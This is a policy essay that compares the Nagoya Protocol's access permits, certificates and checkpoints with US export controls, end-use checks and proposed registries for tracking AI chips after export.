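# Tracking AI Chips After Export: What the Nagoya Protocol's Checkpoints Can and Cannot Teach

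## The Nagoya Protocol and the trade in AI chips

The Nagoya Protocol is an international agreement on biological material that one country supplies and that researchers or companies in another country study, develop and sell. It aims to give supplying countries a share of what others earn or learn from the material. Governments adopted it in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010 as a supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the United Nations treaty on the conservation and use of living nature, and it entered into force in October 2014. US export controls on AI chips are meant instead to keep large amounts of computing power away from governments and companies that the United States sees as adversaries. Since October 2022, these controls have restricted sales of the most powerful AI processors to China and certain other countries.

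Under both the Nagoya Protocol and chip export controls, a government lets something valuable leave the country on conditions, then has to find out from a distance whether people abroad keep to them. The Protocol handles this mainly through documents. It uses a permit at the start, a contract between the two sides, and checkpoints, which are authorities that collect information from users at some stage between research and sale. US officials and legislators are now looking for ways to track chips after export, and one option is a running record of transfers.

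### What the Protocol is for

The Convention on Biological Diversity opened for signature at the Rio "Earth Summit" in June 1992 with three objectives: conserving biological diversity, using it sustainably, and sharing fairly the benefits that come from genetic resources. The Convention's provisions were not enough to achieve the third objective. In 2002 a world summit in Johannesburg called for negotiations, in 2004 the Convention's members gave a working group a mandate to conduct them, and six years of talks produced the *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*.

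Article 2 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, *Use of Terms*, defines a genetic resource as material of plant, animal, microbial or other origin that contains functional units of heredity and has actual or potential value. The word "potential" makes the class very wide, since soil bacteria may qualify before anybody knows what they can do. The Protocol defines use fairly narrowly, as research and development on the genetic or biochemical composition of the material. Screening coffee beans for a new enzyme therefore counts as use, but importing them to roast does not.

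The provider country grants access to the resource, and the user country is where people research it or turn it into products. A country that acquired the material in line with the Convention can also be a provider, even if the organism does not grow wild there.

Before access, a user must get the provider country's permission, known as prior informed consent. Article 6 of the Protocol bases this requirement on each state's sovereign rights over its natural resources, and a state may choose not to require consent. The user must also agree on a written contract with the provider, known as mutually agreed terms. The contract may cover disputes, intellectual property, later use by third parties, and what happens if a project that began as pure science becomes commercial. It also sets out what the provider receives in return. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *About the Nagoya Protocol*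 (2015) gives royalties and shared research results as examples, and a factsheet from the Convention adds milestone payments and licence fees. Once the provider country publishes its permit in the Clearing-House, the Protocol's online database, the permit becomes a certificate of compliance, which is recognised internationally as evidence of lawful access.

So far this is a familiar system of permits and contracts. The less familiar part is the user country's duty to take measures to ensure that genetic resources used on its territory were obtained with the consent and terms that the provider country's law requires. The user country must also designate checkpoints to help monitor this. In effect, one state agrees to look out for breaches of another state's rules in a place where the other state has no officers.

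The Protocol's rules are meant to encourage use. A provider country earns nothing from a plant that nobody studies, so the Protocol's members have agreed to promote research, with simplified access for non-commercial projects, and to give due regard to health emergencies in which scientists need samples quickly. They hope the money and knowledge that flow back will give countries a reason to conserve what they have.

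### What the chip controls are for

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. In policy discussions the term usually means only the expensive kind used in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way and sets out the usual case for governing AI through its hardware. Developing a leading model often takes thousands of these chips working together. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, so they are hard for a government to withhold. Chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to hand over and officials can count, and only a few firms control the key steps in making them.

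The US government had acted on similar reasoning before that paper appeared, introducing broad controls on advanced semiconductors on 7 October 2022. Gaps in the controls showed almost at once. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recounts that Nvidia and other US designers kept supplying Chinese customers with slightly slower chips that were nearly as good for training AI models. The government widened the rules in October 2023 and issued further major updates in December 2024 and January 2025. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes the controls' main aim as limiting the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build high-end data-centre chips.

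The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, administers and enforces these controls. Its main tool is the export licence, which permits an exporter to send a controlled item to a stated destination and user. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, meaning the applicant can expect a refusal, and others case by case.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of the Nvidia H200 and of chips with similar or lower performance. The applicant must certify that shipments there will not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, though it may test samples from a batch. The buyer must also screen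 its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network. The policy for these chips has shifted from refusal towards rationing, and the agency explains the conditions partly as a way to keep the destination's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States.

Re-export is the sending of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and US law claims authority over that as well. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a reexport?*, the rules cover US-origin goods abroad and some foreign-made goods, such as those in which controlled US parts make up more than a quarter of the value, or more than a tenth for certain destinations. A distributor in Malaysia who sells a controlled chip to a buyer in China may therefore need a US licence even if neither firm is American. The January 2026 change did not extend to re-exports, so an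 H200 sent to China from the United States gets a case-by-case review, while one sent from a third country faces a presumption of denial.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. For example, a crate may never reach its stated address. A data centre's owner may also take lawful delivery of servers and quietly sell them on a year later, which is harder to catch because every document was accurate when it was signed.

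### Two routes across a border

Suppose a university team wants a soil bacterium from a forest abroad. It applies to the provider country's authority, negotiates terms, receives a permit and carries the sample home. The team publishes its results and deposits a culture in a collection, where other scientists can request it years later. A company then finds a useful compound in it, applies for a patent and eventually sells a product. By then the sample may have passed through several institutions, and the people holding it may never have met the people who signed the contract. BGCI's *Introduction to the International ABS Framework Teaching Notes* (2019), training material from a network of botanic gardens, describes researchers and holders of collections as key parties in the chain of custody of plant material and says they often have little awareness of the rules. The ABS Clearing-House's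 guide suggests placing checkpoints at stages the user must go through anyway: starting research, claiming rights in an invention, or selling a product.

A US company usually designs the chip, and a factory elsewhere, often in Taiwan, makes it. A server maker builds it into a machine with other chips, a distributor buys the machines in bulk, a reseller finds a customer, and the end user installs them in a data centre. Some sales skip a step or two. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told Emily Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each transaction creates an opportunity for smuggling. The designer, who knows the product best, often has no direct dealings with the end user.

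On either route the first country loses sight of the item early. The ABS Clearing-House acknowledges that monitoring is difficult when the research happens outside the provider's jurisdiction. Feldgoise makes nearly the same point about chips: because the factories are abroad, US law enforcement has more trouble noticing a diversion or stepping in to stop it. The American position is in one way weaker. A provider country at least had the sample on its own soil and could have refused the collector there, whereas a chip made in Taiwan and sold elsewhere in Asia may never enter the United States at all. (The testing condition for H200-class exports to China is an exception, as it brings at least part of each shipment within reach of a US laboratory.)

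The two systems also differ in how the first country learns of a breach. Under the Protocol, it should hear from the user country, whose checkpoints publish reports that the provider can compare with its original permit. BIS relies mostly on information it gathers itself, through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions, and end-use checks, which are official visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as declared. These methods have led to prosecutions, but smugglers have still diverted hundreds of thousands of chips.

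None of these sources compares the two regimes, but their purposes imply some differences. Probably the most important is that a user of genetic resources often needs something from the state later. A company that wants a patent or permission to sell a medicine has to apply to an official, who can ask where the material came from. The holder of a diverted server needs no such approval, since the chip works as soon as it has power and cooling. Officials at a checkpoint can only question people who come to them, and the chip trade has no obvious equivalent of the patent office after export. Timing also matters, because a court can order a company that failed to share its profits to pay years later, but nobody can take back a model already trained on smuggled chips.

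The Protocol also depends on user countries being willing to enforce it. Its members joined by treaty, and many of them provide some resources and use others, so they have some interest in the arrangement working. China has no such interest in enforcing a US control aimed at China. At most, a system of foreign checkpoints could rely on cooperation from the countries that chips pass through on the way. Belfield notes that the main producing states, such as Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, currently cooperate because they are concerned about China and allied with the United States. It is much less clear whether countries that merely host distributors would cooperate for the same reasons.

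Other differences make chips easier to track than biological samples. A sample contains units of heredity, and a laboratory can often grow more of it, so a record of one vial gives little information about how much of the organism exists or who else has it. Chips can't be grown this way. Their number changes only when a factory makes one or somebody destroys one, so a register could in principle account for every chip. It would not need to run for long, either. Belfield points out that new generations of chips make older ones uncompetitive within a few years or even months, while a bacterium in a freezer may become valuable decades after its collection.

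### Who has written about the comparison

Almost nobody has connected the Nagoya Protocol to the trade in AI chips. Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025, comes closest, but it mentions the Protocol only in a footnote. Belfield asks what countries outside a joint AI project between the United States and its allies should receive. Belfield observes that many international agreements look like "deals" and gives the Protocol as an example, in which poorer countries provide genetic resources in exchange for benefits. In the analogy to AI, the genetic resources correspond to the "data commons" on which developers train their models, and chips are not part of the comparison.

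Yet the same paper proposes a system for tracking chips that partly resembles the Protocol's. Belfield's chip registry would record each chip's identity, owner and location, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to it. This would create a chain of custody, so the last recorded holder would have to answer for a missing chip. Auditors would check the register at random. Belfield takes these ideas from other writers on chip policy and from the nuclear field, and doesn't mention the Protocol's permits, transfer terms or checkpoints.

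Bot Populi's *Large Looting Models* also links the Protocol to AI through data. It criticizes the Protocol for covering only physical biological material, so that companies could sequence genes, share the sequences freely and train AI models on them. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to control access to a resource that has no physical form, but it is not directly relevant to locating a chip.

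Scholars of AI governance have mostly looked for precedents outside biodiversity law. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, lists the bodies that have inspired proposals for international AI institutions, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, CERN, financial standard-setters and various arms control agreements. Biodiversity law is not on the list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes similar proposals for governing computing power, with the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as prominent models. As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare the Protocol's checkpoints with the tracking of chips. Any lessons the Protocol offers for chip tracking must therefore be inferred from sources written for other purposes.

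The nuclear precedent is appealing because, as Belfield points out, training a leading model takes large, visible and expensive installations, and the supply of chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. These reasons apply best to a big data centre, which an inspector can find and visit. They apply less well to a few hundred servers sold through a distributor and two resellers in different countries, where an investigator has to reconstruct the sequence of sales. The proposals in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also depend on technical mechanisms, such as computing meters inside the chip, that do not yet exist in a form good enough for enforcement. Documents are available now, and the Protocol's members have years of experience requesting them in other jurisdictions. However, a record can be complete and correctly signed while the chip it describes is in another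 country.

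## What the Protocol requires at its checkpoints

Article 17 of the Protocol requires each member country to designate "one or more checkpoints". According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 17. Monitoring the Utilization of Genetic Resources*, these should be relevant to the use of genetic resources, or to collecting information about it, at "any stage" from research to commercialisation. The article does not require a checkpoint at every stage. A country can meet the numerical requirement by naming one office at one stage of its choosing, but it must be able to show that the office is "effective", a word the article leaves undefined.

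The phrase "as appropriate" occurs five times in the article, all in its first paragraph. It qualifies members' duties to take monitoring measures, to require users to supply information, and to pass that information to the provider country and the Clearing-House. It also qualifies whether checkpoints collect or receive the information, and whether the information concerns the permission, the source, the contract "and/or" the use. A government could ask users where a sample came from, never ask about the contract, and argue with some justification that it had complied. The wording is stricter in only two places, where it says that checkpoints "must be effective" and that a member must act when users do not comply.

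In a brief for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, Munoz Tellez (2020) attributes the Protocol's vague wording to the compromises negotiators needed to reach any agreement. The brief, *The Nagoya Protocol International Access and Benefit Sharing Regime*, also points out that no earlier international instrument had set rules on monitoring inside user countries, so even a loose duty was new.

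*Study on Options for Implementation of Checkpoints and a System for Monitoring* (Lago Candeira, 2014) describes a draft list of five possible checkpoints that negotiators considered: a national authority in the user country, public research funding, publishers of research results, patent offices, and authorities that approve products for sale. The final text left the list out. One large group of countries wanted checkpoints only to collect the user's information and send it on, while letting the application proceed. Another large group wanted lawful access to be a condition of whatever the user was applying for. Article 17 requires only the first approach, though members may go further.

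For chip tracking, the choice to use checkpoints as collection points probably matters more than the number of checkpoints. A collection point gathers information for others to act on but doesn't block anything itself. The equivalent for chips would be something like an office in Malaysia that logs a reseller's licence number without asking whether the servers are still in the building.

### From permit to communiqué

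Under Article 6 of the Nagoya Protocol (Centre for International Law, *2010 Nagoya Protocol*, 2010), a provider country that requires consent must issue a permit or equivalent document at the time of access and notify the ABS Clearing-House. Once published, the permit serves as the certificate of compliance. Lago Candeira notes that the two documents differ only in scope, since the permit is national and the certificate international. The Clearing-House gives each certificate a unique identifier and emails copies to the issuing authority and, unless their identities are confidential, to the provider and the user.

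Article 17 sets nine minimum fields for the certificate:

- the issuing authority
- the date of issue
- the provider
- a unique identifier
- the person or organisation that received consent
- the subject matter or genetic resources it covers
- confirmation that the parties established mutually agreed terms
- confirmation that the user obtained prior informed consent
- commercial use, non-commercial use or both

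A country must supply the listed information only "when it is not confidential". A draft electronic form of June 2014 marked in advance the fields for provider, user, resource and type of use as possibly confidential. Lago Candeira objected because he feared that authorities would come to treat those fields as optional, and he pointed out that the country issuing the permit would lose most. With all four blank, a reader would learn only that an authority had approved access on a certain date. The issuing country could still use the identifier to look up its own permit, but a checkpoint abroad would have little to compare with the sample in front of it.

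Even a complete certificate records only one past event. It is evidence that the user obtained the resource lawfully and that a contract exists, but the contract's contents stay private. No field covers where the sample is now, how much of it exists or who else holds it, and Article 17 has no rule for updating the certificate when the sample changes hands. In Belfield's proposed chip registry, every transfer would update the record.

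At a checkpoint, the user presents the certificate and information on how they are using the resource. Users without a certificate supply similar details, mostly as free text. Lago Candeira expects this group to include two kinds of people. Those holding material from before the Protocol took effect would show the original consent and contract, and those whose material came from a country that requires no consent would declare where they got it. He urges checkpoints to ask about all material, whatever its age, because any exemption can let people use unlawfully taken samples undetected.

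The user country then publishes what it has learned as a checkpoint communiqué. In many cases the communiqué could list only the country of use, the certificate's identifier, the source, the resource and the type of use. The Clearing-House automatically sends it to the authorities of both countries and to the person who originally received consent, unless that person's identity is confidential. Anyone else can read it online.

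Up to this point, no one is required to have checked whether the information is true. The ABS Clearing-House describes the provider country as best placed to do so, because its officials can compare the communiqué with the original permit, including the confidential parts. If something doesn't match, they can contact the user or the user country. But Lago Candeira observes that the Protocol does not explicitly assign this task to anyone, so each provider country has to give it to an office with the staff to do it. Peru, for example, set up a national commission in 2004 against biopiracy, the taking of biological material or traditional knowledge without permission. A country with no such office may do nothing with the communiqués it receives.

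### What the user country owes the provider

Checkpoints gather information to help the user country meet its wider duty to see that people on its territory obtained their material lawfully. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 15. Compliance with Domestic Legislation or Regulatory Requirements* also requires the country to respond when users break the measures it has adopted for this purpose, and to cooperate over alleged violations "as far as possible and as appropriate".

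Lago Candeira calls the main duty an obligation of result, meaning that the members agreed on the outcome and left each government to choose its own method. He also notes that states rarely bind themselves to monitor compliance with another country's rules. Norway does so directly. If a country requires consent for the use of its genetic material, Norwegian law allows people to import that material for use in Norway only in line with the consent, and whoever holds the material is bound by the consent's conditions. Elsewhere, an offender might face anything from a deadline for producing the papers to a block on the product.

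The duty depends on the provider country having access rules, because without them user countries have nothing to enforce. Article 15 also concerns whether the parties established a contract. If the user later breaks it, the provider has to rely on the separate provisions for contract disputes.

Article 16 extends the same duties to traditional knowledge, such as a community's knowledge that a certain bark reduces fever, but the checkpoints in Article 17 cover only genetic resources. Lago Candeira concludes that without checkpoints for traditional knowledge, authorities would discover its unlawful use only by chance, however severe the penalties. He recommends that countries use the same checkpoint for both. Patent offices are awkward checkpoints for traditional knowledge, because an examiner who learns that a community already knew of the remedy may decide that the invention isn't new.

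If the user country fines the company and bans its product, the user country keeps the fine and the provider country receives nothing, which defeats the treaty's purpose of sharing benefits. Lago Candeira therefore advises provider countries to let offenders legalise their access afterwards, perhaps with a surcharge. The provider would have a strong bargaining position, because the company would already have invested in a product it could lose. This works because the provider wants a share of the proceeds, but an exporting country that wants to keep a chip from certain users gains little by selling the holder a late licence.

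### How countries have designed their checkpoints

The European Union places most of the work on users. The *User Compliance* chapter of Regulation 511/2014 requires them to use "due diligence" to check that access was lawful. They must seek, keep and pass on to the next user the certificate and the relevant contract information. If there is no certificate, the file must include the date and place of access, a description of the resource, its source, any later users, and any permits and terms. A user who still doubts that access was legal must get a permit and a contract or stop using the resource. Users must keep these records for 20 years after the use ends.

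Of all the measures connected with the Protocol, this comes closest to a chain of custody. But the holders keep the records themselves and no central register links them, so an investigator would have to go from one holder to the next, relying on each to have kept them.

EU users must file declarations at two points. The first is during research with outside funding. Wageningen University & Research's *To declare or not to declare* explains that any external grant, public or private, triggers the duty, but an organisation's own budget does not. The researcher declares after receiving the first instalment and obtaining all the genetic resources for the project, but before the final report. The second point is the final development of a product, when the user must also submit the certificate's details or equivalent information. Users submit an online form, described in the European Commission's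 *DECLARE user guide*, to the national authority.

Besides receiving declarations, national authorities must check users according to a risk-based plan and when they receive relevant information about a breach, with special consideration for concerns that provider countries raise. They may inspect records and visit premises. Each member state sets its own penalties. Lago Candeira wrote just after the regulation was adopted that the authorities seemed remote from the laboratories where genetic resources are used, though he expected this to vary between countries.

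The gap between the two declarations can be long. A company that pays for its own research declares nothing until its product is nearly finished, and it may never declare if it shelves the project. The advocacy group Natural Justice's *Two worlds Nagoya* (2017) criticises the EU regulation for covering only material that users obtained after both the EU and the country of origin had ratified the Protocol. Most if not all provider countries think that using the material should trigger the duty to share benefits. On the EU's reading, a company that starts work today on a bacterium collected on a 1995 expedition falls outside the rules, which is the kind of exemption Lago Candeira warned about.

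The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026) describes South Korea's six checkpoints, which are in different ministries. Anyone, Korean or not, who uses foreign genetic resources in the country reports to a checkpoint that they have followed the provider's procedures. If there is an allegation or other sign of a breach, the checkpoint may investigate and recommend steps to bring the user into compliance. Because the checkpoints are divided by ministry rather than into successive stages, a single user may well deal with only one. The Korean design adds the power to investigate on a tip, without waiting for the user's report, although a recommendation is a weak response if the investigation finds a breach.

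Patent offices are the oldest idea for a checkpoint, and governments have given them very different powers:

| Patent system | What the applicant supplies | What follows if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The country that supplied the material, and whether it gave any consent it requires | A possible criminal penalty, with no effect on the patent |
| Cuba | For foreign material, the country of origin, the source and the prior informed consent | The application lapses, but the office may not refuse the patent on this ground |
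| Andean Community | A copy of the access contract, for material from a member country | The authorities can refuse the patent or declare it invalid later |

This is how Lago Candeira described the rules in 2014. The Andean Community, a bloc that includes Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, has the strictest system of the three, but it protects only its own members' resources. According to the law firm Covington's briefing *The Nagoya Protocol at Its 5th Anniversary* (2019), the French and German patent offices report inventions involving biological material to the environmental agencies, which can then check compliance, but the patent does not depend on the outcome. In 2019, India was consulting on a draft guideline that would have made applicants prove compliance with the rules of any Protocol member whose material they had used.

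A patent office has leverage over people who want patents. But many products reach the market without a patent, so the negotiators' list also included the authorities that approve products for sale. Lago Candeira proposes at least two checkpoints, beginning with the public bodies that fund research. A funder can suspend a grant or demand the money back, and it deals with researchers early, when missing paperwork is still fairly easy to correct.

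Some governments have put checkpoints at the border. The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2026 analysis lists border control or quarantine offices in Albania, Bahrain, Indonesia and Zimbabwe, and Ecuador has a customs checkpoint alongside one for intellectual property and two in environmental authorities. Border officers may see the sample itself, which a patent examiner usually doesn't, but they can't tell from a packet of seeds whether anyone intends to research the seeds.

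The design closest to having a checkpoint at every stage is still a proposal in Cameroon, where a national study recommended collecting information at thesis defences, at publication, when samples are transferred, when someone files for a patent or trademark, and when a product needs market authorisation. The government is preparing an order to designate these checkpoints. More than half of the Protocol's members have not yet designated any checkpoints.

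### One shrub, from permit to shop

In a hypothetical case from 2019, a botanist from a German university wants to collect seeds of a mountain shrub in a country that belongs to the Protocol and regulates access. She applies for a permit. The whole record depends on her doing so, because if she had simply mailed the seeds home, there would be no permit, certificate or identifier for anyone to look up later. The country's authority grants access for non-commercial research, the two sides sign their terms, and the authority publishes the permit.

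Because a foundation is paying for the project, the botanist has to file the EU's research declaration before her final report. She would not have to file one if the university were paying from its own budget. This step also depends on her, although the foundation at least knows that the project exists. After she files the declaration, the German authority sends the information to the Clearing-House, and a communiqué reaches the provider country, where an official compares it with the permit and finds nothing wrong.

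In 2022 she gives seeds to a small cosmetics company interested in a compound from the leaves. She must hand over the certificate and the relevant terms, and the company must ask for them. No official sees the transfer. If she forgets and the company doesn't ask, it has the seeds without the documents, and officials in the provider country still believe the shrub is only in a university greenhouse. A German inspector might find the gap during a planned check, but only if this company is among those picked.

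The company spends three years developing an extract with its own money and lawfully declares nothing. In 2025 it applies for a patent. The patent office reports inventions of this kind, so information can now reach an environmental agency without the company sending it. This works only if the application makes clear that the extract comes from biological material, and the company can still get its patent whatever the agency finds.

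By 2026 the company has a face cream ready for sale and must file the second EU declaration with the certificate's details. If it does, the communiqué goes out, and the official in the provider country rereads the permit, sees that it covers only non-commercial research, and asks the German authorities for help. With a finished product at stake, the company has every reason to negotiate. If the company has lost the papers or never had them, and files nothing, no communiqué goes out unless a German authority picks the company for a check or follows up the patent report. Without a communiqué, someone from the provider country would have to notice the shrub's name on a jar to discover the product.

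## What must be recorded when an AI chip is exported or resold

The US government collects most of its information about an exported AI chip before the chip leaves, when the seller applies to BIS for a licence. Unlike a Protocol permit, a US licence has no published certificate that officials in other countries can look up, so a customs officer in Kuala Lumpur, for example, generally doesn't know what the licence covers.

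### The licence file

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China and Macau requires an unusually full file. Besides the sales cap, the laboratory test and the customer screening, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the applicant to supply:

- the number of units already shipped to commercial customers in the United States, and the chip's performance figures
- evidence that the exports will not delay US orders or take factory capacity away from US customers
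- confirmation that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses
- a description of the physical security at the buyer's site
- a list of intended remote users located in China, Russia or six other countries, or with a parent company there

Much of this information depends on what the buyer reports. The exporter must get the names of remote users from the buyer, or from anyone else in the deal who knows them, and give them to BIS. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that nobody will transfer models trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission. BIS intends to confirm the relevant statements routinely, by any method it thinks appropriate.

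That will be hard in China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that owners can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide who benefits. The file is also weak because none of the required certifications includes the chips' serial numbers. If an inspector later found an H200 in the wrong building, the certifications would not show which licence it was exported under. The inspector would have to rely on the seller's invoices, which might not show it either.

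Exporters must keep their records for five years. The EU requires 20 years for genetic resources, but five is probably long enough for chips, because newer generations surpass them quickly.

Section 743.2 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export rules also requires exporters to report after shipping certain high-performance computers to a listed group of countries. US law therefore has a precedent for making sellers report back, but a delivery report can't show whether the buyer resold the machine a year later.

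### Resale and re-export

Until November 2026, a Malaysian distributor could usually sell AI servers to a Malaysian data-centre company without a US licence if the buyer had no parent in China or another restricted country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees an above-normal risk of diversion. Sellers now need a licence to export or re-export advanced chips to these countries, and for an in-country transfer, which is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country.

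Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the transaction is reported. The seller must report it, whether exporter, re-exporter or local reseller, according to the law firm briefing Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Most lawful sales of these chips in the five countries should therefore leave a record with BIS, either as a licence application or as a report. In this respect the US rules now go further than the Protocol, under which two laboratories can exchange a sample without telling any official. But BIS will have records only from sellers who comply, and a resale between two local companies in Japan, for example, would normally need no US licence.

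The November rule also applies to people who had no part in the original sale. If a data centre starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, whoever holds the chips needs a licence, even if they bought them third-hand. Norway's rule on genetic material also covers later holders. Under either rule, these holders may never have seen the conditions.

The record needs to include where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, as well as the buyer's name and address, because the licence duty depends partly on that location. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) suggests that exporters use software to search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. Avellar says this works for screening buyers before a sale but can't monitor them afterwards.

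Record-keeping also begins before the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out how chip factories should vet new customers and improves reporting on newer customers that may pose a greater risk of diversion. Chip factories are a good place to collect information because there are few of them and every chip starts at one.

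### End-use checks

BIS uses end-use checks to compare the paperwork with the physical goods. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a check after shipment begins with specialists searching shipping records, licensing records and intelligence reports for risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the buyer.

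The specialist recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or unverified. An unverified result means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused entry or had disappeared. BIS should put the company on a watch list after an unfavourable or unverified result, and an unfavourable result should also prompt an investigation.

The Nagoya Protocol does not require on-site checks, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes few of them. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 reports 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 54 before a licence decision and 1,786 after shipment. The agency processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025. These figures cover every kind of controlled good, and the report does not count chips separately.

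The total has risen from a little over 1,400 checks in 60 countries the year before, according to a House bill reproduced on Congress.wiki. The bill gives the number of export control officers abroad in 2025 as only 11. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the checks, according to the annual report, so if there were 11 of them all year, each averaged nearly three a week, often across several countries.

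According to the inspector general's audit, BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 14,600 of the roughly 9.35 million exports to those destinations. The export total appears to include goods that need no licence, so the rate for controlled goods must be higher, but the audit does not give it.

Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the agency's case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. The other 76 were overdue for closing, and half of those had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not added the Chinese companies in 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors, partly because the case system can't send reminders and officials have to open each file to see its status. BIS accepted the audit's recommendations. The public version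 blacks out the goods involved, so readers can't tell whether any of the missed checks concerned AI chips.

A provider country with few staff may leave a communiqué unread, and BIS evidently had the same problem with its own inspections. Outsiders would have found the problem at BIS harder to notice, because inspection results stay inside the agency. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025) explains that since 2025 BIS has had to report to congressional committees every year on end-use checks and on licences involving blacklisted companies. These reports give legislators an overview but don't help a foreign official who wants to know about one shipment.

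### What transit and destination states do

In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting US-made high-performance AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit and had to give 30 days' notice. This creates a record only of people who apply, and smugglers have no reason to apply.

In November 2026, the United States blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed International and six affiliates over suspected diversion of Nvidia hardware to China. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reported that the Malaysian government said it would notify its 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements. A day later, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reported that customs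 and enforcement agencies would help review shipments. The government has since ordered the projects not to host the seven companies or lease capacity to them.

On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He told parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). With the list, Malaysia could track shipments in a public registry. Malaysia therefore still had no complete record of who had imported the chips, though it had required permits to export them for more than a year.

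Singapore was reviewing the US rule in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

BIS's annual report describes agreements negotiated directly with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that let them invest in advanced US chips under security conditions. The report does not list those conditions. It also mentions trade agreements that require several other countries to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement.

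China controls chip imports for its own purposes. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves foreign chips selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also purchases Chinese ones. Chinese officials may therefore know well how many licensed H200s arrive, but they have little reason to tell BIS where the chips go next.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends placing US investigators with foreign governments and sharing data with customs authorities in places such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Hong Kong. Johari's request suggests that at least one of these governments would accept the data.

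### Proposals for a chip registry

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider system than Belfield's registry of owners and transfers. It would track critical components as well as finished chips, from the factory to the organisations that use them for AI development, and combine a global registry with customer screening and checks on a chip's location after sale. The aim is to make a worldwide pause in training very large models enforceable, so the registry would have to cover chips inside the United States too, whereas one for export control could begin at the border.

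In some designs for a chip register, the manufacturer enters each chip when it is made, and both parties to a sale confirm the transfer within about a week. Without the buyer's confirmation, a seller could report chips as sold and keep them or send them elsewhere. Buyers would prove their identity when they opened an account and name the people who really own the company. Chip owners would also report chips they had rented out, lost or destroyed, and the register could leave out small purchases by gamers.

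A register would make inspections much more useful. Suppose a data centre has registered 2,000 chips and secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Without the register, the inspector can only count the chips in the room and compare the total with what the owner claims to have bought.

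The register would work less well against two parties who collude. A shell company could confirm that it had received 100 servers, send them to China and then close. The register would correctly name the company as the last recorded holder, but the company would no longer exist. Early inspections of new buyers would therefore probably do more good than perfect records.

Avellar doubts that BIS can do the inspections alone, even with the $450 million the administration has requested for it in fiscal year 2027. Avellar suggests having BIS accredit independent auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. Another legislative approach, the Chip Security Act, would require sellers to build location checks into the product.

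### The Protocol's elements and their counterparts

Compared with the Protocol, the US system has a strong start and a physical inspection that the Protocol lacks, but it has almost no way for two governments to see the same record. BIS did not design its rules with the Protocol in mind.

| Protocol element | Nearest equivalent for AI chips | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prior informed consent | Export, re-export or transfer licence | Many sales outside the listed countries need no licence |
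| Mutually agreed terms | Licence conditions and the seller's contract | Later holders may never see them, and no benefits flow back |
| Certificate of compliance | None | Foreign officials cannot look up a licence |
| Checkpoint | End-use check, at a stretch | US officers do the checking, and only for a small sample |
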